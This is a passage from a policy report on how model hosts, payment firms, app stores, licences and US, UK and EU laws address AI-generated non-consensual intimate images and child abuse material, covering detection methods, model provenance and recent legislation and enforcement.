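The easiest check is hash matching, which services also use to recognise known abuse images. The host compares each upload's hash, or fingerprint, with those of files that it or another site has already removed. The hash depends only on the file's contents, so renaming the file does not change it. 404 Media traced the re-uploads using Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models, which included Civitai's hash for each one. Hugging Face could have used the same kind of list to find exact copies. But hash matching misses altered copies, because any change to a file's contents gives it a new hash, even if the change has no visible effect on the pictures. It also misses newly trained files, which aren't on any list.

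Hosts can also search names, descriptions and example pictures. In May 2026 Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for words often associated with NCII and CSAM and found more than 29,000 models. They warn that such a word in a model's name does not prove what the model is for, so a person would have to check each one. At five minutes per model, this would take one moderator about 2,400 hours, or 60 working weeks, which is a substantial but feasible job for a large company.

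Examining an add-on's weights or its response to random noise can help find files trained directly on abuse material. These methods are less useful for NCII, because a likeness add-on may contain nothing sexual to detect. The sexual content can come from the base model or from a second add-on that the user loads at the same time.

A host that wants to prevent NCII may therefore have to restrict models of real people, as Civitai did, because it is easier to decide whether a model depicts a real person than to predict what its users will do with it. Such a rule also removes models with legitimate uses. Two of the re-uploaded files depicted Vladimir Putin, and 404 Media notes that people might want them for mockery or criticism, although the vast majority of the files depicted female celebrities. A site could keep some legitimate models by allowing people to upload models of themselves after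 an identity check.

### What provenance methods can establish

Model provenance methods try to work out which model a file came from. For a complete model, the simplest approach is to compare its weights with those of known releases. Let w be the list of weights in a known release and w′ the list in the file under examination. The relative distance between them is

d = |w′ − w| / |w|

If someone has only lightly fine-tuned the release, d will be close to 0. Two unrelated lists of weights with the same length and overall size are nearly at right angles, which gives a d of about √2, or 1.41. A host could therefore recognise many derivatives even if their uploaders had removed every mention of the original. A host cannot compare an add-on this way, because it contains only a correction to the weights. The host can tell from the shapes of the add-on's matrices which design it fits, but several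 models may share that design.

A small weight distance d shows where a model came from, but not what the changes do. Fine-tuning on dogs could move the weights as far as fine-tuning on pornography. Heavy retraining and merging with other models make the origin harder to establish, and hosts cannot examine files that people exchange privately.

Casper and colleagues list provenance among the open technical problems for open-weight models. They value it mainly for studying how models spread and are used. They also note that an open-weight model may be modified many times, often in different countries, which makes it hard to decide who is accountable. Provenance can help by identifying the original model, but it does not identify the person who made the model harmful.

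Labels on finished images have a similar gap. Black Forest Labs attaches metadata to images from its hosted service so that other sites can recognise them as AI-generated. For its open-weight models, it links to the technical standard so that developers can add the metadata themselves, but someone making NCII at home has no reason to add it.

### Services, payment firms and app stores

Many people make NCII without downloading a model, by uploading a photograph to a "nudify" service that returns a nude version. Kamachee and colleagues cite an analysis that counted more than 24 million visitors to 34 providers of synthetic NCII in September 2023. These services are easier to act against than individual users because they need a public website, customers and usually some way to collect money.

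A payment firm can cut off that money without going to court. The Civitai case suggests that this can be quick and effective against a business that depends on card payments. It does not work on people who share files for free, as the archivists did. Payment firms' commercial priorities may also differ from the public interest. Their pressure on Civitai led to bans on content about self-harm and several fetishes, most of which is unrelated to real people's likenesses.

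App stores can refuse or remove nudify apps, which makes them harder to reach from a phone. Websites remain available, as do programs that people run on their own computers. Blocking the apps is most likely to stop casual users, including teenagers, who might not look for an alternative.

### Licences that require filters

Some licences, such as those for Black Forest Labs' most capable open-weight models, require filters. These terms bind people who accept the licence, and normally only the developer can enforce them. A woman whose photograph someone has altered is not a party to the licence, so she usually can't sue that person for leaving out the filter, though she may have other legal claims.

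To enforce the licence, the developer has to discover the breach, identify who is responsible and decide that the case is worth pursuing. This is easier with a business, which has a name, an address and a product the developer can try. Losing the licence could also force the business to withdraw that product. An anonymous user at home risks very little, because the developer can neither observe them nor cut off their access.

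Black Forest Labs says it monitors the open developer community for misuse and sends takedown requests to websites, services and businesses. When someone shares a derivative that breaks the licence, the company can cite the breach in its request, though the host may still refuse if no law requires it to comply. The company can't do this for the smallest FLUX.2 models, which have a permissive Apache licence, so it would have to rely on the host's own rules or the law.

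The company relies partly on hosts to limit harmful derivatives of its models. In February 2026 it wrote that Civitai and Hugging Face "continue to improve their moderation" of unlawful files, and that this would help. Three months later, Kamachee and colleagues found the 29,000 suggestively named models on the same two sites.

### Which laws apply to whom

Legislators can ban an image, the tool that made it, or a platform's failure to remove it. The table shows how the main US, UK and EU rules differ.

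| Rule | What it targets | Who has to comply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act, criminal offence | Publishing an image, or threatening to | Individual users | In force since May 2025 |
| US Take It Down Act, removal duty | Published images | Platforms | In force since 19 May 2026 |
| UK creation offences | Making or requesting an image of an adult | Individual users | In force since 6 February 2026 |
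| UK removal duty | Published images | Platforms and search services | Enacted April 2026 |
| UK nudification offence | The tool | Makers and suppliers | Enacted April 2026 |
| UK CSAM-generator offence | The tool | Makers, owners, suppliers and some hosts | Enacted April 2026, not in force in late August |
| EU AI Act prohibition | The AI system | Providers, including some model developers | In force since 2 December 2026 |

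### The US Take It Down Act

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" of an identifiable person online. A digital forgery is an intimate image, made with AI or any other technology, that a reasonable person could not distinguish from a real one. If the person is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the person did not consent to publication, that the image is not a matter of public concern, and that the publisher intended or caused harm. If the person is a child, prosecutors must show that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to sexually arouse someone.

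The maximum prison term is two years for an image of an adult and three for an image of a child. Threatening to publish a forgery is also a crime. Making a forgery and keeping it private is not an offence under this Act, although other laws may apply.

The Act also requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted, and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. This helps a victim who finds a particular picture online, but it helps less against a generator, which can make a slightly different picture each time, so the victim may have to find and report every one. At the peak rate of the Grok episode, about 6,700 images an hour by one count, more than 320,000 new images would appear within the 48-hour limit.

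The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. When enforcement began, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints and reported that it had written to 15 major companies, including Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Reddit and X, but not the model hosts Civitai and Hugging Face. The duty covers intimate images, so it could apply to an explicit example picture on a model's page but not to the model itself. For the same reason, it does not require Apple or Alphabet to remove nudify apps from their app stores.

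The FTC (2026) also sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools, objecting that they appeared to have no process for victims to request the removal of images. A company could fix that by adding such a process and honouring the requests, while still offering to undress people in photographs. Companies that don't comply could face civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, or about $5.3 million for 100 ignored requests if each counted as one violation.

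Some nudify companies may dispute that the duty applies to them. The law firm Nelson Mullins (2025) quotes part of the definition, which covers services that primarily provide "a forum for user-generated content". A tool that returns a picture only to the person who requested it does not obviously provide a forum. The Record, a news site, reports that the Act also covers services that regularly publish or host intimate images shared without consent. FTC staff wrote in their letters that they had reason to believe the companies were covered.

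Federal authorities have taken stronger action against sites that publish the images, seizing several domains (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). Some states have gone further and targeted the tools. Minnesota passed a law against nudification technology, and xAI, the company behind Grok, sued in July 2026 to block it on free speech grounds. Masnick (2026), in Techdirt, condemns nudify apps but thinks the law is unconstitutionally broad.

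### UK offences covering tools

UK law already prohibited making, possessing and distributing AI-generated CSAM, but not the models specialised to make it. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years. This is any "thing" made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images or to help create them. The definition includes programs, services and information in electronic form, which is broad enough to cover an add-on file.

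The offence depends on the purpose for which someone made or adapted the tool, so it should not cover a general image model, even if a user could misuse it. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* states that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models to produce CSAM. The factsheet describes a web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims of sexual abuse. The new offence would let police act against such files without first finding an image made with them.

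A host that stores a user's file does not commit the offence if it did not know what the file was and removed it promptly on finding out. This gives hosts a strong reason to act on reports, but little reason to search for prohibited files themselves. Company directors and managers can be personally liable if they consented to the offence or knowingly allowed it. The offence covers acts abroad by UK nationals and UK companies, but it may be hard to enforce against a foreign site with no presence in the UK.

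The offence had no practical effect for at least the first few months, as the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked it as not in force in late August. The law firm DWF lists image generators and online takedown processes among the changes already in effect, but it may mean a separate offence covering tools for making intimate images of adults. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) explains that this second offence targets nudification tools and that both offences apply to companies as well as individuals.

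The same Act requires platforms to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours, and search services to stop showing them. A company commits a crime if the regulator, Ofcom, formally orders it to comply and it does not. Under the US Act, by contrast, a platform that breaks the removal duty faces civil penalties.

### The EU prohibition on nudification systems

The EU prohibition applies earlier than the removal duties because it covers the system that makes the images. An AI system intended to make NCII or CSAM is unlawful even if its operator removes images efficiently. A nudify service that satisfied the FTC could therefore still break EU law.

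It is also the only rule in the table that clearly allows action against the provider of a general-purpose system that lacks reasonable safeguards. That provider could be a model's developer, although it is uncertain how the rule treats weights published on their own. It is even less clear how the rule treats a site that only stores other people's files, since the main duty falls on the provider. The prohibition has applied only since 2 December 2026, so there is no enforcement record to settle these questions.

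### Individual users

The US Act generally applies to a user only when they publish an image or threaten to. In the UK, the Ministry of Justice's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026) brought into force offences of creating, or asking someone else to create, a fake intimate image of an adult. These offences can apply to someone who runs an open-weight model at home and never shares the images, but the police are unlikely to find out unless they search the person's devices for another reason.

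In the United States, the Constitution can also limit prosecution for private possession. Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reports that a federal appeals court ruled in August 2026 that the First Amendment protects possessing AI-generated CSAM at home if it does not depict a real child. The defendant still faces charges of producing and distributing such material. The ruling does not protect NCII, which by definition depicts a real person.

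The first person convicted under the Take It Down Act, an Ohio man, received a 15-year sentence in September 2026. His devices held over 3,000 abuse images, some of them real and others made with AI. He also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. The maximum sentence under the Act is two or three years per offence, so the other crimes probably account for most of his sentence.

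The case began when a woman told police that she and her mother had received 31 calls and texts in nine days, some with threats and sexual images. Local police charged the man with misdemeanours in January 2025 and again in April, but more women reported harassment in June, and the case then went to the FBI. His messages to the victims gave police a reason to investigate, which they may never have for someone who makes similar images and shows them to nobody.
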